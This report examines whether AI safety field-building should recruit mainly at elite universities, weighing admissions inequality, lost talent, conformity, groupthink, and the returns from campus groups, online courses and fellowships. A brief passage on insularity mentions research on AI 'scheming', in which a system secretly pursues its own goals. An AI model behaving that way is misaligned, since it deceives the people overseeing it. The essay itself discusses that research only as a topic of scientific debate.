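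The students who undermatched mostly lived in small districts, where they might be the only pupil of their ability in their year and had probably never met a teacher who had attended a selective college. College recruiters visited schools in big cities, so they rarely met these students. An AI safety funder who recruits in the same places will miss most of them too. But most of these students do go to college somewhere, so a student group or an online course could still reach them.

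Researchers disagree about the size of the problem. Chetty and colleagues found that differences in applications explained only a fifth of the gap in attendance at Ivy-Plus colleges. They point out that Hoxby and Avery inferred family income from where students lived, while their own study used each family's tax record, and that colleges had expanded their outreach since the earlier study. The two studies also compared different groups of students. A middle-class student with excellent scores may apply to Harvard at nearly the same rate as a millionaire's child even if a poor student with those scores doesn't.

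Applications matter more at public universities, where children from the top 1% were 62% more likely to apply to a selective flagship than middle-class children with the same scores. The gap was especially large among out-of-state applicants. The University of Michigan tested a remedy by sending able, low-income pupils in the state a letter promising four years of free tuition. Most would have qualified for that much aid anyway, but the letter raised the share who applied from 26% to 68%. Uncertainty about the cost therefore caused a good part of the undermatching at Michigan.

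### Changes to admissions since 2023

In June 2023 the Supreme Court barred colleges from considering applicants' race, which made preferences for the rich harder to defend. Several states have since banned legacy preference, mostly at public universities, which had seldom given it much weight. California's ban, which took effect in September 2025, also covers private colleges. Stanford chose to keep the preference and give up state money for student aid.

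Many colleges stopped requiring test scores during the pandemic. MIT restored its requirement in 2022, and Harvard, Yale, Brown, Dartmouth, Caltech and Stanford all announced in 2024 that they would do the same. Researchers at Dartmouth found that some disadvantaged applicants had withheld scores that were low for Dartmouth but impressive for their schools, and that would have helped them. Requiring scores may therefore help some poorer applicants, though some critics of the tests expected it to hurt them because rich families can pay for coaching. Since scores predict later success and the three preferences don't, requiring scores should make a place at these colleges a slightly better sign of ability. The University of California, by contrast, stopped considering scores in 2021, so recruiters can now infer less about test performance from a place at Berkeley than they used to.

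Some colleges have also begun recruiting in more rural and urban areas and offering free tuition to more families. Fortune (2025) reports that the Trump administration has suggested it is illegal to target needier students, while college leaders believe it is legal. In Britain, Cambridge moved to scrap its state-school admissions target in 2025, after the state-school share had fallen for two years (Times Higher Education, *Cambridge’s state school intake falls again as target scrapped*, 2025). The share recovered the following year.

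### How much scientific talent is lost

The best evidence of lost talent comes from a study of inventors. Alex Bell and colleagues linked American patents to tax records and, for children in New York City, to school test scores. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half. Differences in mathematics scores at about age eight explained less than a third of the gap in invention rates between richer and poorer children. Even among children with the highest mathematics scores, those from rich families were much more likely to patent something later.

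Bell and colleagues attribute much of the remainder to exposure. Children who grew up near inventors in a particular technology were more likely to patent in it, which general ability can't easily explain. They calculated that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from the bottom 80% of families invented at the rate of white men from the top 20%. That figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it assumes that the groups differ only in opportunity.

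Other studies show the same skew among scientists. Paul Novosad and colleagues found that the average Nobel laureate in the sciences had a father at about the 90th percentile of income in his country. Allison Morgan and colleagues surveyed more than 7,000 American professors in eight fields, including computer science, and found them up to 25 times as likely as other Americans to have a parent with a doctorate. The rate was nearly double that at the most prestigious universities. Neither result measures lost talent directly. Able parents tend to have able children, and a professor's child also learns early what a research career is like. Both studies looked at people who had succeeded, so they can't show how much of the skew each of these causes explains.

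*Climbing the Ivory Tower*, a study of American academics' backgrounds, found that academics from poorer families published as much as others on average, but were more likely to publish nothing and also more likely to have an outstanding record. If AI safety depends on a few exceptional people, a funder should care far more about the outstanding records than about the average. But these academics had already overcome the obstacles to getting a post, so they may be unusual among people from poor families.

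Bell and colleagues' figures suggest that much of the loss happens during school. Some children who were excellent at mathematics at eight have fallen behind or lost interest by 18, and a funder will not reach them by moving a student group from Princeton to Penn State. By contrast, the Olympiad contestants from poor countries were still excellent at 18, and many of them then dropped out of mathematics. Bell and colleagues also found that at the colleges which produce the most inventors, students from richer and poorer families went on to patent at fairly similar rates, so organisers at MIT or Berkeley have a reason to make sure that poorer students come to their meetings.

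### The argument within effective altruism

In *What's the justification for EA being so elitist?* (November 2023), Pinsent asked why effective altruism should look for the top 1% of people instead of the top 10%, if that meant having far fewer people. Pinsent's examples of elitism included student groups at selective universities, high salaries, and a programme that gave secondary-school pupils scholarships of $50,000. Richard Chappell, a philosopher, replied that the best expert in many fields achieves far more than ten people who are barely in the top 10%. Chappell thought that median research in philosophy had very little value, and that funders presumably believed the same of AI safety. Pinsent agreed that the answer depended on whether this was true, but doubted that it was true of most jobs in the movement.

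The psychologist Geoffrey Miller had taught a course on effective altruism four times at a large American state university, and judged that only three to five of about 80 students would have been competitive for research jobs in the movement or good at explaining it to the public. Miller attributed this mostly to intelligence. Pinsent objected that a teacher who judges intelligence partly by how well students discuss the ideas will naturally find that intelligent students understand them. Miller agreed that this was a danger, but said that 23 years of teaching and the students' admission scores gave an independent idea of their ability.

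Miller's conclusion supports the funders' choice of campuses less than one might expect. Miller defended being selective about people, but suggested in the same comment that Texas and Michigan might have more very bright students than Harvard or Columbia. Three to five strong candidates in 80 is also a respectable yield for an elective course at an unselective university, and nobody has reported a figure for the same course at Harvard to compare it with.

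*Should EA shift away (a bit) from elite universities?* bases its case on how many undergraduates student groups could reach. Eight groups at the eight Ivy League universities could reach about 63,000, while eight groups at the largest well-ranked universities could reach 287,000. Reaching more students helps only if suitable ones come forward on their own.

Other critics objected to who makes decisions. A Canadian newcomer observed that a handful of people from rich countries decided how to spend billions of dollars on behalf of the poor, and argued that what the movement called merit was often the result of an expensive education. Another member wrote that people who don't need help are the least likely to know what the world's problems feel like. Joel Tan, a colleague of Pinsent's who comes from a country where selecting an elite is government policy, added that many of the world's most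 able people live in low- and middle-income countries, and that a movement without popular support will struggle to win political power.

Defenders mostly answered that recruiting at a university reflects a judgement about leverage, not about anyone's worth. David Nash wrote that the movement exists for its beneficiaries, and that it makes sense to ask the most from people who have had the most privilege. A CEA staff member agreed that students at these universities have unfair advantages, and expected most people with very valuable careers to come from elsewhere, but thought a small team should still use the advantages that exist. This is a good answer to the charge of snobbery, but it doesn't show that the leverage is as large as the funders think. It also didn't console an organiser at an unlisted university, who wrote that CEA seemed to have favourite children.

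Another reply is that applicants for first jobs have little to show an employer besides where they studied. Two writers in the movement argued instead that employers should consider prestige when hiring senior staff and ignore it when hiring beginners, who need the opportunity more.

One of the leaders of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the movement, had helped to screen perhaps 10,000 applicants for more than 50 posts, and had noticed no relation between attending a famous university and success in its test tasks. When a colleague asked for data, the leader found that 13 of the 41 people (32%) on the research and executive teams had attended one of the world's top 25 universities. In a 2019 survey of the movement, 22% of respondents had attended a top-20 university. With only 41 people, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance, and the organisation didn't record where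 its applicants had studied. The count therefore supports neither side, but the test tasks are a reply to the claim that employers have only an applicant's university to judge by.

The third defence is that making education more equal is a separate task. One commenter pointed out that many people already work on the prospects of American students at ordinary colleges, so a funder trying to prevent a catastrophe would do little good by joining them. This is partly right, since an AI safety funder can't reform Harvard's admissions and its duty to the public is to reduce the risk. But a funder that gives retreats, mentors and contacts mainly to students at rich universities adds to the existing inequality, even if it had no part in creating it.

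On fairness, the evidence supports the critics for the private American colleges, where equally qualified applicants have unequal chances because of their parents. The case is weaker at Berkeley, where the inequality arises before admission. On efficiency, the data show that a selective degree is a noisy signal of ability and that many able students are elsewhere. They don't show that spending another dollar elsewhere would find more researchers, because none of these studies measures the cost of finding or persuading such people.

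A funder could improve on the noisy signal of admission while still recruiting at these universities. John Salter, who had come to favour more selectivity after running an organisation, suggested that someone who got into Oxford despite being born poor is probably much cleverer than richer classmates. This holds if the richer students had help that raised their chances of admission without raising their ability, since a poorer student would then have needed more ability to get in. Programmes such as MATS and SPAR could test this by asking applicants about their parents' education and whether they had received a Pell Grant or free school meals, then comparing the later research of fellows from the same university.

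## Whether elite selection favours conformity over originality

A university could treat rich and poor applicants equally and still pick the wrong people for research. Critics make two complaints, either of which could be right without the other. Some say that admission rewards applicants who have spent years meeting other people's criteria, and so favours compliant achievers over original thinkers. Others worry that people from the same few places may share assumptions and overlook the same mistakes, however original each of them is.

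### The "excellent sheep" argument

The best-known critic of the students themselves is William Deresiewicz, who taught English at Yale for ten years. According to The New York Review of Books, he published his first essay on the subject in 2008, soon after Yale refused him tenure, and later built the book *Excellent Sheep* around it. The essay, *The Disadvantages of an Elite Education* in The American Scholar, describes Yale students as "world-class hoop-jumpers and teacher-pleasers" who got an A in every class, however dull, and also took up eight or ten activities. It argues that they are afraid to take risks because they have never failed. Deresiewicz thought some students at less prestigious colleges were there because they were more independent-minded and had worked hard only at what interested them.

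ArtsJournal's *Excellent Sheep* quotes Deresiewicz as saying that these students "will perform to the specifications you define" without thinking much about why. If he is right, they would be a poor choice for the parts of AI safety that have no settled methods, where nobody can supply the specifications.

Deresiewicz's evidence was mostly his own students and friends. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who teaches at Harvard, replied in *The Trouble With Harvard*, published in The New Republic, that he did not recognise the students described and that Deresiewicz had no grounds for calling students elsewhere more curious. But Pinker thought Harvard chose badly. He wrote that Harvard was commonly known to pick at most 10% of its students on academic merit alone. He said the others were also chosen for sport, music or charity work, and then skipped lectures for these activities. Pinker wanted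 universities to select by test scores.

Chetty and colleagues found that academic ratings predicted later success but ratings for extracurricular activities did not, which fits Pinker's diagnosis better than Deresiewicz's. A funder who accepted Pinker's diagnosis would still recruit at selective universities, but would prefer those that admit students mainly on academic ability.

### Grades, test scores and creativity

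Students with good grades tend to be slightly more creative than others, the opposite of what we would expect if schools rewarded obedience at the expense of originality. *Creativity and academic achievement* (2017) combined 120 studies of 52,578 people and found an average correlation of 0.22, which had not changed since the 1960s.

A correlation of 0.22 is weak. If grades and creativity both follow a bell curve, the 1% of students with the best grades are about four times as likely as the average student to be among the most creative 1%. Selecting only those students therefore wouldn't select against creativity, but it would miss about 96% of the most creative 1%.

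Intelligence tests are no better at predicting creative achievement. *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?* (Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues, 2021) combined 30 studies and found a correlation of 0.16 between test scores and what people had created. The link was stronger in science than in the arts. The data covered hobbies and professional work but not the rare people who transform a field, who matter most if impact is heavy-tailed.

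Among very able people, test scores predict scientific output. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* followed 1,586 people who had been in the top 1% for ability and had taken the mathematics SAT by age 13. More than 25 years later, those with higher scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication, even among people with the same level of degree. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) report similar findings among people who attended universities of similar calibre. Unlike a patent, which has to be new in some respect, a publication can be quite conventional.

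None of these studies tests Deresiewicz's claim directly. Grades reflect both ability and willingness to follow instructions, so admitted students could be more original than the average person but less original than equally able students whom the university rejected. Recruiters need to know about the second comparison, but there is little direct evidence on it.

### What Harvard graduates do next

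Critics also point to how many graduates take jobs in finance and consulting. The Harvard Crimson reported that among Harvard seniors entering work in 2025, 21% were going into finance, 18% into technology, 14% into consulting and 8% into academia or research. When asked where they hoped to be in ten years, 12% of seniors said academia and 10% said technology, so some were starting careers they did not expect to stay in.

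These choices change too quickly to reveal much about character. The share entering finance or consulting fell from 47% in 2007 to 39% in 2008, and then to about a fifth in 2009 after the financial crisis (Bhayani, *Surveying the Class*). The Harvard Crimson (2012) reported that education attracted more of the class of 2011 than any other sector, after a recruiting drive by Teach for America and similar organisations. By 2025 the share entering finance or consulting was back to 35%.

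This is encouraging for field-builders, because it suggests that many Harvard students will follow a good recruiter into unusual work. But excellent sheep would behave the same way, since a student who would have joined a consultancy because it was hard to get into might join an AI safety fellowship for the same reason.

Career plans also varied with family income. In another of the newspaper's surveys, a third of Harvard seniors from families earning $500,000 or more planned to enter finance and 9% planned to enter academia. Among seniors from families earning under $40,000, 19% planned to enter each (The Harvard Crimson). The students who could best afford a risky or badly paid career were less likely to choose academia. This supports Deresiewicz's complaint about security, though rich students may just know more people in finance.

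Harvard is also a poor guide to other campuses. In 2018, 39% of MIT's bachelor's graduates were going on to graduate or professional school, compared with about 17% of Harvard seniors in 2025. Separate figures in MIT's *Student Placement* show that about two in five of those continuing their studies were aiming for a doctorate.

### Why similar people miss the same mistakes

The complaint about groups doesn't depend on anyone being a sheep. Suppose n researchers each estimate how promising a research direction is, and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors. Averaging their estimates is then only as accurate as averaging

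n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With ρ = 0.1, 100 researchers are worth about nine independent ones. With ρ = 0.3 they are worth about three, and recruiting another 100 like them adds almost nothing. A funder who worries about groupthink therefore needs to know how large ρ is, and how much of it comes from where people studied.

No study of scientists directly measures whether elite selection favours conformity over originality. The nearest evidence concerns sex, race and class. *Intersectional inequalities in science* shows, using millions of American papers, that scientists' race and gender are strongly related to the topics they study, so a field that recruits narrowly will probably neglect some topics.

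Hofstra, Kulkarni and colleagues (2019), in *The Diversity-Innovation Paradox in Science*, looked for new ideas in the work of about 1.2 million people who earned American doctorates between 1977 and 2015. They counted a dissertation as novel if its abstract was the first to link two concepts, and measured its influence by how many later dissertations made the same link. Interviewed by Crawford (2020) for *Stanford study provides evidence of the ‘diversity-innovation paradox’ in academia*, Hofstra gave the example of a 1987 thesis that first linked HIV to monkeys. Forty-seven later dissertations repeated the link, nearly 70 times the average.

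Women and members of racial minorities introduced more new links, but other scholars took up those links less often. Equally influential work also helped their careers less. According to *Why so Few, Still?*, the odds of becoming a professor were about 5% lower for women and 25% lower for underrepresented minorities, and the gaps were wider among people whose work had more impact.

Hofstra and colleagues conclude that science undervalues these ideas. *Diverse Identities Are Irrelevant to Science*, an article from the National Association of Scholars, an American advocacy group, replies that minorities would have less successful careers if universities had admitted them by lower standards. Lower admission standards can't easily explain why equally influential work earned unequal rewards. It is harder to rule out that some of the new links were less useful, since a link can be new because nobody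 else thought it worth making.

*The Innovation Recognition Paradox* (Biliotti, Riccaboni and colleagues, 2026) disputes part of the original finding, based on 261,452 single-author papers by US-based scholars. Women's papers cited more surprising combinations of sources from different disciplines, while men's combined slightly more surprising concepts within a field, which is closer to what Hofstra and colleagues had measured. Which group looks more original therefore depends on the kind of originality measured. As in the earlier study, women were rewarded less for equally innovative work. Their papers appeared in less prestigious journals and tended to receive less credit in later citations.

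The best evidence on class is historical. *Climbing the Ivory Tower* covers scientists at American universities between 1900 and 1969, and treats a word new to the scientific literature as a sign of a new concept. It reports that scientists whose fathers were at the 25th percentile of income published 17% more papers containing such a word than those whose fathers were at the 75th. But the scientists from richer families were 50% more likely to be nominated for a Nobel Prize, and the gap remained among scientists with similar publications and citations.

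Part of the reason may be whom people work with. ROCKWOOL Foundation Berlin's *Why Class Background Matters for Professional Success* reports that academics who were the first in their families to go to university have fewer co-authors and more often write with other first-generation academics. A funder who hires a few people from unfamiliar backgrounds may therefore gain little if the new hires' colleagues don't read their work or collaborate with them.

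### Diverse teams

Studies of teams mostly favour diversity, but the evidence is less clear than its advocates suggest. *Workplace diversity and innovation performance* (2023) found that nine of 12 studies linked mixed nationalities, ethnicities or cultures to more innovation, but that hardly anyone had tried to replicate such results. The link may also exist partly because successful firms find it easier to hire from many places. *Disentangling the collaboration premium* cites research in which international scientific teams received more citations but did less novel work, perhaps because members who struggle to communicate settle on safer projects.

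Boudreau (2024), in *The Grammar of Diverse Knowledge Combination in Teams*, randomly assigned 872 adults, trained in subjects from law to computer science, to 218 teams of four. Random assignment avoids the problem of who chooses to work together. The teams spent three weeks developing an innovation, and those with an intermediate mixture of knowledge produced the best work. This is good evidence for mixing disciplines up to a point, but little evidence for or against mixing universities, because a physicist and a lawyer from Harvard may differ more in what they know than two computer scientists from Harvard and Ohio State.

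### Insularity in AI safety

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* applies the complaint about groups to the AI safety field. (Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, a publication about AI.) Safety researchers and their funders are concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where they are often one another's friends, housemates and partners. Many publish on their own forums instead of sending papers to conferences, where strangers would review them. When David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

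Transformer's main example of herd behaviour is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Researchers in language processing complained that newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods. Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of its work in the area. A surge of interest followed by a partial retreat would also be normal for a promising idea that proved difficult. The complaints about rediscovery are stronger evidence of herd behaviour, because outside reviewers could have caught the repetition.

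Other researchers have similarly criticised work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They noted that most of the papers came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected dangerous AI soon. They feared a repeat of the 1970s, when scientists who hoped to teach apes language read too much into the apes' behaviour.

Insularity has benefits too. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research team, told Transformer that people he already knew were much easier to assess than strangers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world".

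Nearly all the causes that Transformer gives operate after university. More than half of the respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey had been undergraduates outside the world's top 15 universities, and a graduate of any university can move to Berkeley, join the same house and apply to the same funder. Recruiting on more campuses might therefore do less for independent thinking than sending work to outside reviewers.

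On effective altruism's forum, one commenter cited figures showing that only 20% of Oxford students had jobs during their studies, compared with 57% of students nationally, and argued that such students have less experience of life than equally able people elsewhere. Two writers there who defended some preference for prestigious institutions conceded that these institutions can miss people who have initiative and are willing to take risks.

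### Replies to both complaints

Selective universities also produce many of the critics. Deresiewicz studied at Columbia. An Oxford geography graduate wrote one of the harshest attacks on effective altruism to appear on the movement's forum, and credited the degree with supplying the theory. The post argues that the movement ignores any solution it can't quantify. But a university that produces many of a movement's members will also produce many of its dissenters, even if that university's graduates dissent less often than others. Several of these critics never joined the movement or have left it, so they aren't inside it to correct its mistakes.

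Another reply is that student groups don't recruit the typical student. Someone who spends Monday evenings reading papers about AI catastrophe has already departed from the usual path into banking. This is a fair answer to Deresiewicz, but it was stronger when most academics considered the subject "very fringe", as Krueger recalls. Applications to MATS have since risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and its admission rate is now close to Harvard's. Ambitious students may now want to get into the programme for the credential. Selecting for an unusual interest can also make the group problem worse, because all the members share that interest.

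Finally, some safety research needs advanced mathematics, and an original thinker without it will make little progress on that research. The evidence on early test scores supports this and justifies a high technical standard, but a recruiter with several candidates above that standard can still prefer the one who thinks differently from the rest of the team.

### Tests that could settle it

SPAR has enough applicants to test the claim about individuals. It could give them a technical test and have them sketch a research proposal under supervision, so that they couldn't use an AI model to write it. Reviewers who didn't know the applicants' universities would rate each proposal for originality and soundness. If applicants from selective universities proposed less original research than others with the same technical score, Deresiewicz would be right about the people who matter to a recruiter.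 With about 400 applicants in each group, SPAR would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in originality of a fifth of a standard deviation.

Testing the claim about groups requires an experiment like Boudreau's. A funder could form teams of equal technical ability, with some drawn from a single selective university, some from a single less selective one and some from several universities, and ask them to review research plans containing deliberate flaws. If the mixed teams found more flaws than both kinds of single-university team, the problem would be similarity among team members. If only the teams from selective universities did badly, the problem would be something about those universities.

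The funder could then repeat the exercise with researchers who have worked in Berkeley for several years. If those from different universities now missed the same flaws, recruiting from more campuses would not be enough, and the funder would also have to change where people work and who reviews what they write.

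## How to divide recruiting effort among universities and open routes

Even if exceptional researchers are much more common at a few universities, a funder still has to decide how much to spend there. Each extra organiser at a university tends to add fewer recruits than the last. At Harvard, for example, the first organiser meets the students who were already curious about AI, and the tenth has to find people the other nine missed. At some point, the next organiser would do more good on a campus that has none.

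### Six selective campuses and thirty large ones

Suppose a campus with n organisers yields a√n recruits a year, so that four times as many organisers bring in twice as many recruits. Let a be 10 at each of six selective campuses and 4 at each of thirty large ones. (All these numbers are invented.) One more organiser then adds about a/(2√n) recruits. If that figure differed between two campuses, the funder could gain by moving an organiser from one to the other, so the best split makes it equal everywhere. This happens when n is proportional to a²:

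six selective campuses: 6 × 10² = 600

thirty large campuses: 30 × 4² = 480

selective share: 600 ÷ 1,080 ≈ 56%

Each selective campus gets about six times as many organisers as each large one, but the large ones together still get 44% of the effort. The table compares three ways of placing 54 organisers.

| Placement | Recruits a year |
|---|---|
| Nine at each selective campus, none elsewhere | 180 |
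| One and a half at every campus | 220 |
| Five at each selective campus, 0.8 at each large one | 241 |

In this example, ignoring the large campuses costs more than ignoring the differences between campuses.

The split depends on r, the value of a for a selective campus divided by the value for a large one. With six selective campuses and thirty large ones, the selective campuses' share of the effort is r² ÷ (r² + 5). If the funder raises its bar for talent until a selective campus yields five times as many recruits as a large one for the same effort, that share rises from 56% to 83%. At ten times as many recruits, it is 95%.

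Heavy tails affect the split in the same way. If recruits from the selective campuses are worth twice as much on average, r doubles from 2.5 to 5 and the share is again 83%. But the funder has to place organisers before anyone knows who will succeed, so only the predictable part of the difference in value should affect the split.

The best split also depends on where organisers already work. If other funders pay for five at each selective campus and nobody works at the large ones, the next 24 organisers should all go to the large campuses.

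The square root is a guess. If recruits grew with n^0.8, so that returns diminished slowly, the selective campuses should get 95% of the organisers, compared with 40% if recruits grew with n^0.25. Nobody has measured this for student groups, although a funder could learn something by varying the number of organisers at similar campuses. A group may also need at least one full-time organiser to survive. In that case, the funder could place one at each of 24 large campuses and none at the other six, which would lose about 11 recruits a year.

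The same rule applies to programmes outside universities. For example, a funder should move money from campuses to an online course as long as the next dollar brings in more good people through the course than on campus.

### Online courses

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches AI safety online, grew out of reading groups at Cambridge. It received 450 applications for its 2022 alignment course and made 342 offers, at a cost of £440 a student. BlueDot later looked up what those 342 people were doing and surveyed them in January 2024. It estimated that 18 had worked on AI safety when it accepted them and that 123 (36%) now did so roughly full time.

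Of the 105 additional people, 85 had already hoped to enter the field, and BlueDot credits the course with getting them there sooner. The other 20 had expressed no interest in entering the field when they applied, and BlueDot believes most of them would be doing something else without the course. The whole course cost about £150,000, which comes to £1,400 for each of the 105, or £7,500 for each of the 20.

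To match the BlueDot course's cost of £7,500 (roughly $10,000) per person, the $1.17 million grant to the Harvard and MIT groups would have to bring in almost 120 people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. This comparison probably makes the course look better than it was, because the field grew quickly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and some of the 20 people might have entered it anyway. BlueDot could have checked by also looking up the 108 applicants it turned down.

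BlueDot Impact now offers free courses of 25 to 40 hours, which people can finish in one intensive week. It reports that 25% of graduates find impactful roles within six months. The 25% can't be compared directly with the 36%, which covered about two years. BlueDot Impact says on its *About us* page that it has trained more than 10,000 people and raised $71 million.

The courses reach people whom campus groups rarely meet. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* describes a course for newcomers and for people with experience in policy, security, operations or engineering, and recent students have included teachers and lawyers. BlueDot says it chooses people by betting "on drive and ambition, not CVs" (*Technical AI Safety Project*).

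This breadth suits BlueDot's view of how many people the field needs. BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio* argues that the number of people working full time on AI safety has to grow from about 2,000 to 100,000 by 2030. The Ivy-Plus universities take about 20,000 new undergraduates a year, so they could supply that many only if every student in about five entering classes joined the field. Someone who thinks the field needs only a few hundred more exceptional researchers would have little reason to build anything so large.

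A short course may also teach too little. Someone who hosted about eight retreats for some 60 people in 2022 and 2023 judged that only two of the participants had grasped the core ideas of alignment, and thought BlueDot's material left some of those ideas out. Moving an experienced person into the field costs far more than teaching them. BlueDot's grants for people leaving another career range from $20,000 to $200,000.

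### Remote research projects

SPAR, Kairos's remote research programme, requires more of its participants, who range from undergraduates to people in mid-career. They work with a mentor for five to 20 hours a week over three months, according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*. Because they can stay at home and keep their jobs or studies, the programme suits people who could not afford to move to Berkeley or London.

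Applications to SPAR jumped to 6,000 a round. Kairos says many of the extra applications were weaker, but the number of strong ones also rose, more slowly. It expects to accept about one person for every 12 applications. Kairos kept SPAR's costs low by limiting spending on each participant, including on computing. It now plans to spend more and to hire research managers to support less experienced mentors.

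Mentors, not SPAR's staff, choose the participants, and often want a particular skill such as economics or a certain programming language. SPAR's *Advice for applying* gives the success rates for the autumn of 2025:

| Projects applied to | Chance of getting a place |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 13% |
| 3 to 5 | 20% |
| 6 to 10 | 33% |

If mentors decide independently, each application from the last group had roughly a 5% chance, compared with 9% for the first group. People who applied to many projects did better only because they had more chances. This rewards free time and persistence as well as ability, and a student with a part-time job may not have time to write eight applications. The choice of project also matters, since the most popular one received 249 applications and the least popular received five.

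### Workshops

Short residential workshops cost more per person because of travel, rooms and meals. Kairos planned six between June and November 2026, each with about 30 people. It considers them the best way to get people already familiar with AI safety to switch to working on it full-time.

ML4Good runs its own bootcamps in Britain and France, each lasting about nine days with around 20 participants. Applicants should already have taken a first step, such as completing a BlueDot course or attending a local university group's events. Participants pay for their own travel, but those who live in the region can get some help if they need it.

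Workshops like these depend on courses and student groups for applicants. If a funder cut the groups to pay for more workshops, the workshops might eventually have fewer good applicants, and a count of their successes would not show why.

### Groups at large universities

A new student group can start with $500 and some advice, so little money is at risk. Finding a student willing to run the group is harder than finding the money. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for such students, names the groups at Wisconsin–Madison and Boston University as strong examples from outside the most selective campuses.

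Such a group reaches students who would never have searched for an online course. It selects mostly by who keeps coming, which takes little effort but favours people who like the organisers and have free evenings. At a university with 40,000 students, an organiser can save time by starting in the honours college or an advanced machine learning class.

A group also no longer has to train its own members. An organiser in Wisconsin can introduce a student to the subject and then send them to SPAR or a workshop. This makes small groups more useful than they were when students had to be near Harvard or Stanford to find a mentor.

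### Tests and trial projects

All these routes have to choose among applicants, and the later stages are now extremely selective. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what field-builders have published about hiring, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and that several also leave places empty. According to the review, even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well, and reviewers with thousands of applications can spend little time on each. Reading 6,000 applications at ten minutes each would take 1,000 hours.

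Scores that are only moderately correlated with ability miss most of the best people when places are so scarce. Suppose applicants' scores and true ability both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5. A programme that admits the 3% with the highest scores then rejects about four-fifths of the most able 3%. The review suggests letting people who narrowly miss a place at one programme go straight to the second round at another, which would give some of them another chance with little extra work.

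MATS relies heavily on direct tests. Its job advertisement, *Program Talent Manager*, describes at least three intakes a year of more than 100 fellows each and makes the new manager responsible for designing tests that reveal more about applicants. Such tests apply the same standard to graduates of every university, but MATS's timed programming test, as noted earlier, hardly predicted mentors' later ratings.

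In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders. They gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a reference from a researcher whose judgement they trusted, than to credentials, interviews or publications. Some suggested four-week trials, which could assess four or five times as many people as a full fellowship but would produce less research. Others thought even three months was too short to tell whether someone can work without close supervision.

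This weakens the case for using a university's name to judge applicants. It also helps students who live near the researchers whose references count, many of whom are in Berkeley and London. Open programmes with good mentors could reduce that advantage if each participant left with a detailed assessment that other employers trusted, as some interviewees proposed.

### The case for narrow outreach

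Richard Ngo, who designed the curriculum for BlueDot's 2022 course, has since lost interest in recruiting many people and hoping something good comes of it. Ngo once suspected that early AI safety thinkers, and entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk, had mostly been lucky, but now thinks people can be good enough to keep succeeding, and that the field's best thinkers are still disproportionately those who joined early. Ngo therefore wants to aim outreach at the very best people without softening the message, because those who need a softer message or the reassurance of a crowd seldom think clearly about the subject.

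Another researcher agreed that none of the people they most admired had needed persuading, and thought good public writing, or getting together to work on the problem, had achieved more than introductory university programmes.

Ngo's history counts against part of this, since Ngo admits needing a lot of reassurance before joining the field. Another commenter knew roughly a dozen people who had attended the same college between 2017 and 2020 and now worked full time on AI safety, far more than from other colleges at that university. This suggests that friends influenced one another, and that equally able people elsewhere may have lacked such friends. People who joined the field early have also had longer to build a reputation and faced less competition for attention.

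A third objection is that finding the best people is expensive and error-prone, so it makes sense to spread the ideas widely where that is cheap. Heavy tails support this as much as selectivity. If ability to contribute is lognormal with s = 2, the best of 1,000 people chosen at random will typically be about four times as productive as the best of 100. A wider search is therefore well worth doing, provided that someone can recognise the best person.

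Recruiters can also reach narrow groups off campus. Dewi Erwan, BlueDot's chief executive, has proposed projects to convince groups such as winners of mathematical Olympiads, elite military units, and product managers at fast-growing start-ups (MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*). Agarwal and Gaule's records contain only about 235 new Olympiad contestants a year, so a recruiter could write to each one. Writing to them would reach strong mathematicians in poor countries before many of them leave mathematics, and would cost much less than a network of student groups.

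Kairos admits a wide range of people, then concentrates its attention on the most promising. A student from an unknown university can earn that attention by doing good work, but staff may judge promise too early. People tend to judge those who resemble them more accurately, so staff may hold an unfamiliar background against a student who hasn't yet had time to do good work.

### Communities with few jobs to offer

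When the first AI safety groups were forming, one field-builder argued against organising them as campus communities. Recent technical hiring rounds at Anthropic and Redwood had drawn about 100 applicants per job. The field-builder thought a community would struggle to keep its members if fewer than 1% of them could work in the field, and that organisers would waste much of their time on social events. The field-builder preferred a recruiting pipeline of online courses and workshops shared between universities.

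Others replied that the two employers had listed few firm requirements, so many applicants were clearly unqualified and the ratio exaggerated the difficulty. University clubs for AI in general thrive even though good AI jobs are hard to get. Students are also more likely to take part in something local.

Junior jobs are still scarce. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* found that 6% of the vacancies advertised by eight AI safety organisations were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The sample is small, and organisations fill many posts without advertising them. But *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, Kairos's argument for generalists, projects that research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, roughly as many as BlueDot recently estimated were working in the whole field.

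Diminishing returns apply to the field as well as to each campus. Kairos thinks extra researchers now add less, especially those outside the top 10%. MATS's interviewees attributed this to a shortage of senior people, each of whom can supervise only a few juniors well. If the field has mentors for 500 newcomers a year and those places are full, recruiting another 100 students from Harvard or Penn State will achieve little until there are more mentors.

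Suitable applicants are scarcer for jobs outside research, according to Kairos. Research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, but an opening to run a programme or an organisation may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom at most five are suitable. Kairos counts about seven fellowships for such work, with some 300 places a year. Running a student group at any university is good practice for these jobs, and students can get more of that practice on a large campus with no group than on one that already has a dozen organisers.

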